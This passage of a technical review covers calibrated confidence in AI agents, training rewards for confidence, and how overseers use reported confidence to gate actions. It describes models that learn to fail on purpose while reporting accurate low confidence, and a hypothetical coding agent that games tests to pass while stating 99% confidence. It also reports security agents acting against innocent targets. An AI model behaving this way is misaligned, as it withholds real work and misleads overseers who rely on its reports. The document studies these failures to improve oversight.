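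The difference in tasks probably matters as well. An ALFWorld agent sees its chore at the start and can learn from experience that it usually fails at some kinds. A browsing agent may have to search for a while before it can tell how hard a question is. The two studies' results were more alike when the researchers reduced the influence of difficulty. Hathidara found no reliable gain in telling successful attempts at the same ALFWorld task from failed ones. Li and colleagues found that, among questions of similar difficulty, confidence before the last switch predicted success at close to chance level.

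Later estimates aren't always better, either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their probability of success before, during and after a task. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than those from a standard review of the finished work, although not every difference was significant. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. An agent that reviews its own finished work may find its earlier reasoning persuasive, which would cancel the benefit of more evidence.

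Other results suggest that partial episodes contain information that agents don't express. Li and colleagues had a separate model monitor one agent's BrowseComp episodes for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence was better, at 0.93 against 0.81. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes on two small models' activations predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.86 after the first round of TextCraft, a text-based crafting game. Early prediction was weaker on WebShop, where a probe on one of these models improved from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third.

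These monitors and probes may also be detecting difficult tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. It also describes a failure predictor, FailFast–RestartSmart, trained partly on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task. Hathidara suggests that stated confidence needs a similar training signal. One could test this directly by training a browsing agent to forecast the episode's outcome at every step, then checking whether its confidence distinguishes successful from failed attempts at the same question.

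### Confidence in claims about the environment

An agent can also state how sure it is about its surroundings instead of its chance of success. The two can differ greatly. For example, an agent that has searched every room may be certain that the key isn't in the house, and therefore nearly certain that it will fail. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trains confidence about the surroundings and uses it to choose actions.

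The agent consists of two models. The belief model reads the goal, its previous notes and the latest observation, and writes a list of short claims, such as "The key is probably still in the living room." Each claim has one of seven labels, from "confirmed" down to "unknown". The policy model reads the goal, the claims and the latest observation, then chooses an action. It never receives the full history, so its input stays about the same length however long the episode runs.

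The policy model earns 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The belief model earns the average of four scores, or nothing if its output is badly formatted:

- Tracking: whether the notes include new facts and drop outdated ones.
- Correctness: whether each claim and its label fit the true state of the game, with half credit for a true claim with the wrong label.
- Diversity: how evenly the claims are spread over the seven labels.
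- Success: whether the agent completes the task, with less credit for later steps.

A larger language model judges tracking and correctness. It judges correctness by comparing the claims with the simulated game's true state. Developers can rarely make this comparison on the live web, where nobody has a complete record of the truth.

Singh and colleagues trained the agent on one type of TextWorld game and tested it on three. Its average success rate was 72.8% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 79.3% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 58.3% and 74.0% for agents trained to act directly from the history. On cooking games, however, the larger agent did worse than the one trained to act directly, at 69.0% against 75.5%. With only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown", average success fell to 68.3% for the smaller model and 65.3% for the larger, which suggests that intermediate degrees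 of confidence help the agent act.

The evidence that the labels are calibrated is weaker. Singh and colleagues converted them to probabilities, with "confirmed" as 1, "possible" as 0.5 and "unknown" as 0. The Brier score of the claims, where lower is better, fell from 0.40 at the start of an episode to 0.28 by step 14. That is still worse than the 0.25 expected by chance, which is the score for assigning 50% to every claim, although the paper describes it as better.

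Part of the problem is that the conversion treats "unknown" as 0%, although the instructions define it as having no evidence, which is closer to 50%. Claims with this label were true 68% of the time in an early measurement and 54% in a later one, so the conversion adds a large error. The strongest labels were more reliable, with at least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" claims being true. The diversity score may also encourage hedging, because it rewards the belief model for using weak labels even when it has good evidence for every claim.

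Scoring an agent's beliefs gives feedback on individual steps, which an outcome reward can't do. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) makes this argument for training agents on beliefs that a program can check. In one example, an agent searching for a red cylinder has lifted two cups, and each result narrows down where the cylinder could be. If the episode fails, a reward for the final answer penalises even a careful search, while a reward for accurate beliefs can still credit the agent for what it worked out along the way.

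## How can a confidence reward go wrong?

A confidence reward can make an agent worse while its measured calibration improves. The clearest example is an agent that fails on purpose and correctly predicts its failure.

### Deliberate failure

With a weight of 2 on the Brier term, an honest attempt with probability p of success earns an average reward of 2p² − p. This is negative when p is between 0 and 50%, so the agent does better by failing deliberately and reporting zero confidence, which earns 0. Suppose a support agent has four tickets with an 80% chance of success and six with a 30% chance. If it tries all ten and reports honestly, its expected total reward is 1.20 and it resolves five tickets on average. If it deliberately fails the six harder tickets, its expected reward rises to 1.92, but it resolves only 3.2 tickets on average.

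Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to do this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA, a modified HotpotQA and two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K. They also trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B on some of these datasets. For the modified HotpotQA, they removed two of each question's ten passages. They called a question easy if it needed neither of the removed passages, medium if it needed one and hard if it needed both. An abstention, such as "Unknown", counted as a wrong answer.

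The table gives percentages for easy, medium and hard questions, in that order. A language model identified the abstentions for the two newer models only.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correctness-only | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | RLCR | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Joint Brier, k = 2 | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Joint logarithmic | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 | – |
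| Qwen3-4B | Correctness-only | 66.6 / 43.4 / 21.3 | 0 / 2 / 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | RLCR | 66.4 / 39.8 / 18.9 | 1 / 12 / 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Joint Brier, k = 2 | 64.9 / 32.2 / 13.8 | 3 / 32 / 53 |
| Qwen3-4B | Joint logarithmic | 62.8 / 26.3 / 10.5 | 7 / 45 / 66 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Correctness-only | 63.5 / 38.9 / 16.9 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | RLCR | 64.5 / 40.1 / 21.0 | 0 / 1 / 3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Joint Brier, k = 2 | 60.8 / 21.9 / 6.7 | 11 / 50 / 67 |
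| Gemma 4 E2B | Joint logarithmic | 66.5 / 41.5 / 18.1 | 0 / 3 / 9 |

With the doubled Brier term, the 3B model gave 16% fewer correct answers than the correctness-trained model on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern, because failing deliberately earns more reward only when success is unlikely. The logarithmic reward reduced accuracy more in both Qwen models, as expected from its higher threshold of about 65%. Gemma didn't lose accuracy with this reward, perhaps because it was trained for only 60 steps, compared with 500 for the 3B model and 200 for Qwen3-4B.

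Abstentions alone don't prove that a model has learned to fail on purpose. Before training, Qwen3-4B already abstained on 12% of medium questions and 27% of hard ones. RLCR left those rates almost unchanged, whereas the correctness-only reward removed most of the abstentions.

Tan and colleagues also give three questions from the last training step of the 3B model with the doubled Brier term. The model answered each one eight times:

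- On the first, it named the same production company every time, with 70% confidence in seven responses and 60% in the other.
- On the second, it answered "Hog" twice, with 60% and 70% confidence, and gave up six times with 0%.
- On the third, it gave up all eight times with 0%.

The model had stopped making educated guesses. It either answered with a confidence near 70% or abstained. The second question shows how training reinforces this. If "Hog" is wrong, the two guesses earn −0.72 and −0.98, while each abstention earns 0. The abstentions then score above the group's average of −0.21, so GRPO makes them more likely. The researchers picked these questions by hand, so the examples illustrate the behaviour but don't show how common it was.

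### Why deliberate failure is easy to miss

A developer who compared the 3B model only with its starting point could have missed the problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 44% of easy questions, 27% of medium ones and 12% of hard ones correctly. After training with the doubled Brier term, it answered 53%, 23% and 10% correctly. Since the three groups are about the same size, overall accuracy rose slightly, from about 28% to 29%. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose in all three groups, so the loss is visible only in comparison with the correctness-trained model.

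Calibration metrics don't reveal that a model is giving up, either. On hard questions, the 3B model with the doubled Brier term had an ECE of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.94, both better than the 0.14 and 0.78 with RLCR. Giving up and stating 0% confidence can improve both metrics, because the stated confidence is accurate and the abstentions are easy to rank below real answers.

Accuracy minus the Brier score, the average RLCR reward, is a better single measure because it also counts the lost answers. By this measure, the 3B model did worse with the doubled Brier term than with RLCR in all three groups. But on hard questions, Qwen3-4B did slightly better with the doubled Brier term, at 0.023 against 0.015. The RLCR version was still overconfident by 19 points on those questions, and the doubled-Brier version avoided that penalty by giving up. A developer should therefore also train a correctness-only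 model for comparison and break down accuracy by difficulty.

### When models exploit the reward, and how to stop them

A model doesn't always learn to fail deliberately, even when doing so would earn more reward. On BigMath, the doubled Brier term barely changed the 3B model's accuracy, even on hard problems (31.9%, compared with 32.3% under the correctness-only reward). On DeepMath, the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero, including on easy problems, where the model trained with the correctness-only reward reached 53%. Early in training, the model may have had less than a 50% chance of solving problems that it could later have learned to solve. Once it began to fail them deliberately, it had no correct attempts to learn from.

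Qwen3-4B showed no sign of deliberate failure on DeepMath. It reached 69% with the doubled Brier term and 79% with the logarithmic one. The correctness-trained model reached 45%, but it is a poor comparison because more than half of its outputs broke the required format. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when models will exploit such a reward.

The simplest remedy is to choose one of the safe rewards. For example, the 3B model trained with the scaled-down, bounded logarithmic reward had an accuracy on the modified HotpotQA within half a point of the correctness-trained model's in all three groups.

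Another remedy is to train the confidence tokens separately. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), replacing RLCR's Brier term with a logarithmic score often led the model to refuse to answer and state very low confidence. When the researchers applied the same score only to the part of the output that contains the confidence, the model gained accuracy more slowly than with the Brier score but reached strong results after enough training.

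### Losing accuracy under a safe reward

Under RLCR, an agent can never expect to earn more reward by failing on purpose, yet most of the search agents that Xuan and colleagues trained with it lost accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem of Damani and colleagues, which identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward. Training may never reach that behaviour, because it adjusts the agent's existing behaviour in small steps.

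Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and it states 90% whenever it gives a real answer. Under RLCR, it can earn three different averages:

- −0.27 for a real answer at 90%
- 0 for a non-answer at 0%
- 0.09 for a real answer at 30%

The last option is the best, as the theorem requires. But GRPO can reinforce only what the agent produces. If the agent's samples contain only overconfident answers and non-answers, training favours the non-answers. To recover, the agent must later produce a real answer with suitably low confidence, and even then it gains only 0.09 on average.

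Extreme confidences make the problem worse. The 3B search agent seems to have stated only 0% or 100%. A real answer at 100% earns 2p − 1 on average, where p is its chance of being right, so the average is negative when p is below 50%. At 0%, right and wrong answers both earn 0. When p is below 50%, the agent therefore does better by stating 0%, and it then has no incentive to be right. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires that the agent can state its true probability.

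Accuracy can drift when nothing rewards it, but a reward that favours low confidence can also lower it. Tan and colleagues point out that low-confidence responses are less likely to be correct even before training. Rewarding them therefore leaves the model with fewer correct responses to learn from.

Neither group designed an experiment to test this explanation, but the DeepMath results offer some support. The next table compares rewards that never favour deliberate failure. Its second column gives the slope of the honest expected reward when the chance of success is 10%, which measures the incentive to improve on a hard problem. The last column gives the 3B model's accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems.

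| Reward | Slope at p = 10% | DeepMath accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 1.00 | 53.1 / 39.4 / 41.9 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.33 | 53.2 / 40.5 / 41.7 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.25 | 52.1 / 38.6 / 40.6 |
| RLCR | 0.20 | 51.1 / 38.0 / 39.8 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.17 | 51.9 / 38.8 / 41.1 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.14 | 49.5 / 36.1 / 39.1 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.11 | 33.1 / 22.6 / 29.2 |

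The Brier-log hybrid has the weakest incentive on hard problems, about half of RLCR's, and lost 13 to 20 points of accuracy. The other differences are small, and the hybrid also differs in penalizing confident mistakes harshly. Some of its loss may be a delay, since accuracy generally rose more slowly under the rewards that lean towards underconfidence.

Other results suggest that rare success is not enough to cause the loss. With RLCR, the 3B model lost less than a point on the hard questions of the modified HotpotQA, although it answered only about a fifth of them correctly. Xuan and colleagues trained an agent from the same 3B model. It lost 21 points on Natural Questions but only 3 on the original HotpotQA, where success was rarer. A large loss may require both weak incentives and extreme confidences.

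Xuan and colleagues describe the loss as reward hacking and blame the missing margin between success and failure, which they call a loophole for safe failure. The explanation above also blames the missing margin, but "hacking" suggests that the agent found a way to earn more reward. Under RLCR's own reward, the 3B agent earned more than its MSCR counterpart on HotpotQA but less on Natural Questions, where it looks more like it got stuck in a poor solution.

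MSCR's margin helps under either account, because the agent always gets more reward for being right. Giving the answer tokens their own reward should have the same effect. One could test the explanation by teaching an agent to state intermediate confidences before training it with RLCR. If the explanation is right, accuracy should fall much less than it does without that first step.

Accuracy can also fall sharply for reasons unrelated to the confidence reward. When Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on BigMath, the model improved at first and then lost much of its accuracy under all eight rewards, including the one based only on correctness. Without the correctness-only run, a developer could easily have blamed the confidence reward.

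### Confidence that carries no information

An agent can keep its accuracy and still learn to report nearly the same confidence every time. Its overall success rate is easy to learn because every outcome is evidence about it. Telling likely successes from likely failures is harder and often adds less reward. Hathidara's agents, for example, improved their Brier scores mostly by learning that most steps belong to failed episodes.

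In some training runs, the stated confidence was far from the base rate. Tan and colleagues found that the 3B model's average confidence sometimes settled near 10% and stayed there for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. In one example, the model correctly named the company behind a television series, wrote that the answer came directly from one of the passages, and then stated a confidence of 10. They suspect that the model was using a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100.

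RLCR could have reinforced this mistake. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right about 28% of the time but stated 81% confidence on average. If it had a 28% chance of being right on every question, stating 81% would lower its expected reward by 0.28 compared with stating 28%, while stating 10% would lower it by only 0.03. As its accuracy rose towards 42%, the penalty for stating 10% would grow to 0.10. But if every response in a group states 10%, GRPO has no better number to reinforce.

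The confidence reward can't be the only cause of these problems, because one affected run used the correctness-only reward, which ignores confidence. Most of the problems disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs from the same starting model, so chance played a part. The researchers suggest checking that the written analysis supports the stated confidence. A developer can also plot the stated confidences during training, which makes it easy to spot a run that produces one value for hundreds of steps.

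Adding a reward for varied confidences can reward noise. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on every ticket in a batch, so it should state 60% each time. Under RLCR, stating 50% on half of the tickets and 70% on the rest lowers the expected reward by only 0.01 per ticket, so any larger bonus for variety trains the agent to invent differences. Consistent with this, Hathidara found that AUROC fell as the weight on the spread term rose.

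A ranking term avoids this problem because it rewards differences in confidence only if they separate successes from failures. One such term is coverage, the share of answers that a user can accept, starting with the most confident, while keeping the error rate below a set limit. Suppose seven of ten answers are right and the limit is 10%. The user can accept those seven if the three wrong answers have the lowest confidences, but has no way to choose an acceptable subset if all ten have 70% confidence.

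*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines coverage rewards at several error limits with two diversity terms, uniqueness and entropy. It also includes rewards for correctness, formatting and the Brier score. The researchers kept the Brier term partly because coverage rewards can be noisy early in training, but removing it had little effect or even helped. In that setting, the other terms can evidently provide much of the Brier term's benefit, although this doesn't show that they prevent collapse. In Hathidara's comparison, a ranking score did no better than the Brier score at separating successes from failures.

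A ranking term does not measure whether confidences are too high or too low overall, so a developer who wants usable probabilities still needs a proper scoring rule or a correction after training.

### When the grader is wrong

All these rewards depend on the grader's verdict, so the agent learns its probability of passing the check. Suppose the grader accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones. An agent with probability p of being right then passes with probability

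(1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

Under a strictly proper rule, an agent earns the most reward on average by stating the probability that its work will pass the grader's check, even when this differs from the probability that the work is correct. Take a coding agent graded by tests that accept 30% of faulty fixes and reject 5% of sound ones. If a fix has a 20% chance of being sound, it has a 43% chance of passing, so the reward favors stating 43%. If the fix has a 95% chance of being sound, the reward favors stating 92%. A calibration plot based on the same tests would look perfect because it would also compare confidence with test results, not with whether the fixes are sound.

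If a and b are known and don't vary between tasks, a user can recover the true probability from the stated confidence c as (c − a)/(1 − a − b). But grading error rates usually do vary. Tan and colleagues accept a HotpotQA answer if its word overlap with the answer key (ROUGE-1) exceeds 0.7. "University of South Carolina" would pass against "University of North Carolina", because three of the four words match. The same grader would reject a correct answer that used different words, so an agent trained with it would be underconfident in such answers and overconfident in wrong answers that closely match the key's wording.

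Agents can pass some tasks too easily by guessing, such as yes-or-no questions, where a random guess is right half the time. Tan and colleagues removed such questions from DeepMath, partly because a correct "yes" doesn't show that the model understands the proof. They also list grading noise as a limitation, since it could bias the stated confidences.

A check that the agent can exploit is more dangerous than a noisy one. Suppose the coding agent can attempt a real fix with a 70% chance of passing, or write code that recognises the test cases and passes 99% of the time. The correctness-only reward averages 0.70 for the real fix and 0.99 for cheating, while RLCR averages 0.49 and 0.98, so RLCR raises the advantage of cheating from 0.29 to 0.49. In general, RLCR increases the advantage of moving from a passing probability p to a higher one q whenever p + q is greater than 1, because q² − p²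 = (q − p)(q + p).

The cheating agent would state 99%, which is an accurate forecast of the test result. A user who reads it as the chance that the bug is gone would be badly misled and less likely to review the change. Changing the scoring rule can't fix this, because every proper rule rewards an accurate forecast of the grader's verdict. The developer needs a better check, such as hidden tests or a human review of a random sample of actions. The sample should include actions with very high confidence, because a successful exploit would appear among them.

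## What can an overseer do with the reported confidence?

Suppose the support agent submits "refund, 90%", and a supervisor has to decide whether the software should pay at once or hold the ticket for a person to review. The decision depends on what a correct refund is worth, what a wrong one costs, and how often the agent is right when it states 90%.

### When to let an action through

Say that a successful action gains G, a failed one costs L, and holding back is worth 0. An action with probability p of success then gains pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

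p > L / (G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 9, one wrong refund cancels the gains from nine correct ones. The threshold is therefore 0.9, and the software should pay only if the refund is more than 90% likely to be right. *READY or Not* (2026), which studies when companies can rely on agents, traces such rules to C. K. Chow's 1970 work.

The rule uses p, the probability that the refund is correct, but the supervisor has only the stated confidence. If the agent is calibrated, a refund at 90% breaks even and one at 95% gains 0.5 on average. If only 60% of the refunds it marks at 90% are correct, each loses 3 on average (0.6 − 0.4 × 9). Over a hundred of these tickets, the company pays sixty correct refunds and forty wrong ones and ends up 300 worse off than if it had paid none. Underconfidence loses less here. If the agent states 60% on refunds that are correct 95% of the time, the company holds them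 all back and misses an average gain of 0.5 on each.

Holding back is often worth more than 0, because a person can finish the job. If review subtracts r from the payoff and the reviewer always decides correctly, holding back is worth G − r, and the confidence threshold for acting becomes 1 − r/(G + L). With r = 0.5, it rises from 90% to 95%. Real reviewers make mistakes, so *READY or Not* evaluates the agent and its human reviewers as one system.

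### Accepting only the most confident actions

Under selective execution, the software carries out every action whose confidence c is at least some threshold τ and holds the rest. Coverage is the share of actions that go through, and risk is the share of those that fail:

Coverage(τ) = (actions with c ≥ τ) / (all actions)

Risk(τ) = (failures with c ≥ τ) / (actions with c ≥ τ)

A risk-coverage curve plots, for every confidence threshold, the share of answers accepted and the error rate among them. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports one for 1,218 test prompts. The model was wrong on 7.3% of all prompts, on 2.6% of the most confident 80%, and on none of the most confident 35%. That last group had 427 prompts, so its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.7%.

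A limit on risk can allow tickets that the threshold rule would reject, because risk is an average over all accepted tickets. Suppose 100 tickets have a 98% chance of success and 20 have a 60% chance. If the software accepts all 120, about 8% fail, which satisfies a limit of 10%. With L = 9, the first 100 tickets gain 80 in total and the other 20 lose 60. A supervisor who knows L should therefore apply the threshold to each ticket.

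Selective execution depends heavily on the few reports with the highest confidence, which contribute little to average calibration error. For example, an agent might state 95% confidence on 50 of 1,000 tickets, get only 70% of those right, and be perfectly calibrated on the rest, where it never states more than 85%. Its ECE would be only 0.0125, but with a threshold of 90%, only those 50 tickets would go through, and each would lose 2 on average.

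*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* gives a smaller example with four answers at 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% confidence. In the first case, the first and last answers are right, and in the second, the middle two are. Both cases have 50% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.50, and the same ECE and Brier score. But a user who accepts only the most confident answer gets a right one in the first case and a wrong one in the second. The area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) does differ, at 0.42 in the first case and 0.58 in the second.

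Even when reported confidence ranks steps well, the most confident steps may still not succeed often enough for an overseer to rely on them. In Hathidara's live experiments, even the most confident tenth of early steps had a success rate far below 90%.

### Rewarding coverage directly

CARE, the method in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, trains a model for selective use. It pools 384 or more answers to different questions and sorts them by confidence. For each of seven error limits from 0% to 25%, it then finds the threshold τ that accepts the most answers within that limit. At each threshold, a correct answer with confidence c gets a reward of (c − τ)² if c is above τ and a penalty of the same size if c is below. For wrong answers, the reward and penalty are swapped. With τ = 0.5, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.04 at 70% confidence and a penalty of 0.04 at 30%.

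The table compares CARE with RLCR for Qwen2.5-7B. Each figure is the largest share of answers that a user could accept while staying within the error limit. The mathematics rows come from models trained on mathematics, and the other rows come from models trained on HotpotQA.

| Test questions | Error limit | RLCR | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5% | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| Mathematics | 20% | 57.0% | 76.4% |
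| HotpotQA | 5% | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| HotpotQA | 10% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| Six unfamiliar sets | 5% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| Six unfamiliar sets | 20% | 38.3% | 42.2% |

CARE helps most at strict limits, partly because RLCR's model uses few distinct confidence values. If it gives its top confidence to a large group of answers and 8% of them are wrong, no threshold can meet a 5% limit, and coverage drops to almost nothing. The gain also depends on the model. With the smaller Gemma 4 E2B, coverage on mathematics at the 5% limit rose only from 0% to 0.7%.

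On average, a Brier reward is highest when the model states its true probability, p. The researchers argue that this reward pushes confidence towards 0 or 1, but that is true only for a single outcome. The coverage reward does favour extremes. With a fixed threshold, its expected value is 2p − 1 times a quantity that rises with the reported confidence, so the best report is 100% when p is above 50% and 0% when it is below.

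CARE probably avoids this because it also rewards the model for varying its confidence. A model that has to spread out its confidences earns the most by giving the highest ones to the answers most likely to be right. The results fit this explanation. Removing the coverage rewards cut coverage of mathematics at the 5% limit from 42.4% to 16.3%, and removing the term that spreads confidences across the scale cut it to 20.1%. Removing the Brier term cut it only to 40.3%.

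CARE's drawback is that its confidence numbers need not be probabilities. Even after the researchers rescaled both models' confidences, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08 for CARE and 0.02 for RLCR. A supervisor who wants to accept as many tickets as possible within an error limit would prefer CARE, but one who wants to apply the L/(G + L) rule directly to the stated confidence would have more reason to choose RLCR.

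### Telling the agent how reliable to be

An overseer can also put the threshold in the prompt and let the agent decide whether to answer. He, He and colleagues (2026) trained models this way in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. The user states a confidence target t, and the model either answers or writes that it isn't sure. The reward is the marking scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which matches the threshold rule with G = 1 and L = t/(1 − t).

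In Wu and colleagues' earlier attempt, refusals barely changed with the target, a failure that He and colleagues blame on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose half of a group's responses are wrong answers and half are abstentions. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a 50% target and 9 at a 90% target, but after the division the advantages are ±1 in both cases, so the model gets no signal about which target matters more. Without the division, the advantages are ±0.5 and ±4.5.

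Removing the division lets the largest penalties dominate training, so He and colleagues also scale down the rewards at high targets, more strongly as training goes on. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained with their method, RLEC, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%.

At the 90% target, the model was still about 9 points short. A 30-billion-parameter model missed its targets by 37 points on average on SimpleQA-Verified, which tests obscure facts. A user who asks for 90% reliability therefore can't assume the model will deliver it.

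He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR by applying each target as a threshold to RLCR's stated confidence. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the two had similar risk-coverage curves, but RLEC followed the targets more closely. With the smaller model, the average shortfall was 0.013 for RLEC and 0.090 for RLCR. The evaluation treats a model that answers nothing as having 0% accuracy, so RLCR would score exactly 0.090 if it met the first nine targets and its stated confidence never reached 90%. RLCR was apparently too cautious at the top of the scale rather than unreliable.

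Giving the agent a target allowed finer control than applying a threshold to the confidence RLCR reported. The RLCR model stated only multiples of 10%, so moving a threshold from 81% to 89% changed nothing, whereas RLEC responded to targets one percentage point apart. With a target, the agent also knows the stakes before it commits to an answer.

For oversight, though, a reported number is more useful than an abstention, which doesn't show whether the agent's confidence was 10% or 85%. With a number, a supervisor can adjust the threshold, send the least certain tickets to the most experienced reviewer, and correct the reported confidence by comparing it with outcomes. *GLiDE* (2026) draws the same distinction between a learned "I don't know" and a threshold that the caller applies afterwards, and notes that an application can use both. The support agent could decline tickets that it can't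 judge at all and state a confidence for the others.

### Execute, ask or refuse

Many agents have a third choice, which is to ask a question. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, extends the threshold rule to robots that receive instructions in plain language. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the operator sets a cost for each response to each kind:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
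|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

CATWAY estimates the probability of each kind of instruction and picks the response with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise unsafe. The expected penalty is 20(1 − p) for executing it, p + 2(1 − p) for asking, and 4p for refusing. The robot should execute only if p is above 18/19 (about 95%), refuse if p is below 40%, and ask in between. If the operator changes a penalty, the thresholds change without retraining.

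CATWAY derives the probabilities from several answers rather than a single stated number. It asks the model to classify the instruction ten times, asks once more for scores of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, and combines the answers with a formula fitted to 432 labelled household instructions. Derner tested CATWAY on three small models, each with and without a reasoning step. The table gives the average cost per instruction. The new settings are a production cell and an indoor delivery robot, and TRUST-NAV is a smart-home benchmark by other researchers.

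| Method | Model calls | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| One set of stated probabilities | 1 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Prompt that lists the costs | 1 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Prompt for a response, no costs given | 1 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the household set and the new settings. It was also more cautious with harmless instructions, executing 72% of the clear household ones, compared with 92% for the prompt without costs. Outside the household set, only two of the six model configurations had significantly lower costs with CATWAY than with the prompt that lists the costs. Derner also rescaled the stated probabilities on the same household data, and these did as well as CATWAY on TRUST-NAV with one call instead of eleven. A single well-adjusted report may therefore be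 enough for some uses. All of these results come from decisions on text, and no robot carried out the plans.

### Judging an agent by its actions

An agent can describe a situation correctly and still act too readily. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests agents that respond to simulated network break-ins. The agent reads logs, alerts and emails while an attacker advances, and it can isolate a machine, block a domain or reset an account. Barnes scores containment only by the agent's actions, not by the claims in its report. Four models each handled 40 incidents. The fourth column is the share of incidents with a wrong action, counting only those in which the agent acted.

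| Model | Acted | Took a wrong action | Wrong, if it acted | Actions backed by trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 38% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 43% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54% |

All four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often acted against innocent targets as well. Barnes concludes that they lack restraint rather than the ability to detect attacks, and calls Sonnet 4.5 partially calibrated. The agents state no probabilities, so "calibrated" has a different meaning here. Sonnet's lower error rate comes largely from acting less often. When it did act, it was wrong about as often as DeepSeek.

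The threshold rule also shows a weakness in the environment's reward, which gives 1 for a correct containment action and subtracts 0.5 for a wrong one. Ignoring a small penalty per step, acting raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being right exceeds 0.5/1.5, or one third. DeepSeek had the highest reward and Sonnet the lowest, although Sonnet took wrong actions in the fewest incidents. An operator who considers shutting down a healthy server a serious mistake would need a much larger penalty for wrong actions.

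An overseer should ask the agent how confident it is in each consequential action. A security agent may be 95% sure who the attacker is but have much weaker grounds for isolating a particular machine.

### Before relying on the number

A supervisor needs outcomes from the company's own tickets to find out what the agent's 90% means. With enough of them, a simple formula can correct the scale. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* uses a version of Platt scaling:

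ln(c′ / (1 − c′)) = a · ln(c / (1 − c)) + b

Here c′ is the corrected confidence, and the fitted constant a is positive, so the correction keeps the reports in the same order. If the agent is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90%, the correction lowers that report to about 60%, and the software holds the refund. But no correction can add information, so if the agent can't identify any group of tickets that it gets right more than 90% of the time, nothing should go through.

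The correction has to be fitted on tasks similar to those where it will be used. A correction fitted on 500 HotpotQA examples was applied unchanged to other datasets, where ECE was 0.27 for both RLCR and CARE. This agrees with earlier evidence that calibration transfers poorly to new kinds of questions and shifts when an agent moves to live web search.

Derner's results show the same problem leading to too much caution. One model, run without a reasoning step, classified each household instruction ten times. When it called an instruction clear all ten times, it was wrong on 38 of 199. A gate fitted to that error rate and using only these votes asked a question about every such instruction. In the new settings, all 42 of these instructions were in fact clear, so every question was unnecessary.

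A supervisor also has to verify the threshold on tickets that weren't used to choose it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that corrects the stated confidence and then selects a threshold with a statistical bound on the risk. If the threshold is fixed in advance and 29 randomly chosen accepted actions contain no failures, the supervisor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%. The same confidence that the rate is below 1% requires 299 actions without a failure, and 0.1% requires about 3,000. If a failure does 999 times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 99.9%, and few companies could collect enough checked cases to trust a report at that level.

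The check has to continue after deployment, because tickets, tools and policies change. Suppose a reviewer examines 50 randomly chosen accepted refunds each week, and 90% should be right. If accuracy is still 90%, ten or more errors would occur in only about 2% of weeks, so the company could set its alarm at ten errors. If accuracy fell to 75%, the alarm would go off in about 84% of weeks. If it fell only to 85%, the alarm would go off in about 21% of weeks, so small changes like this take several weeks to detect.

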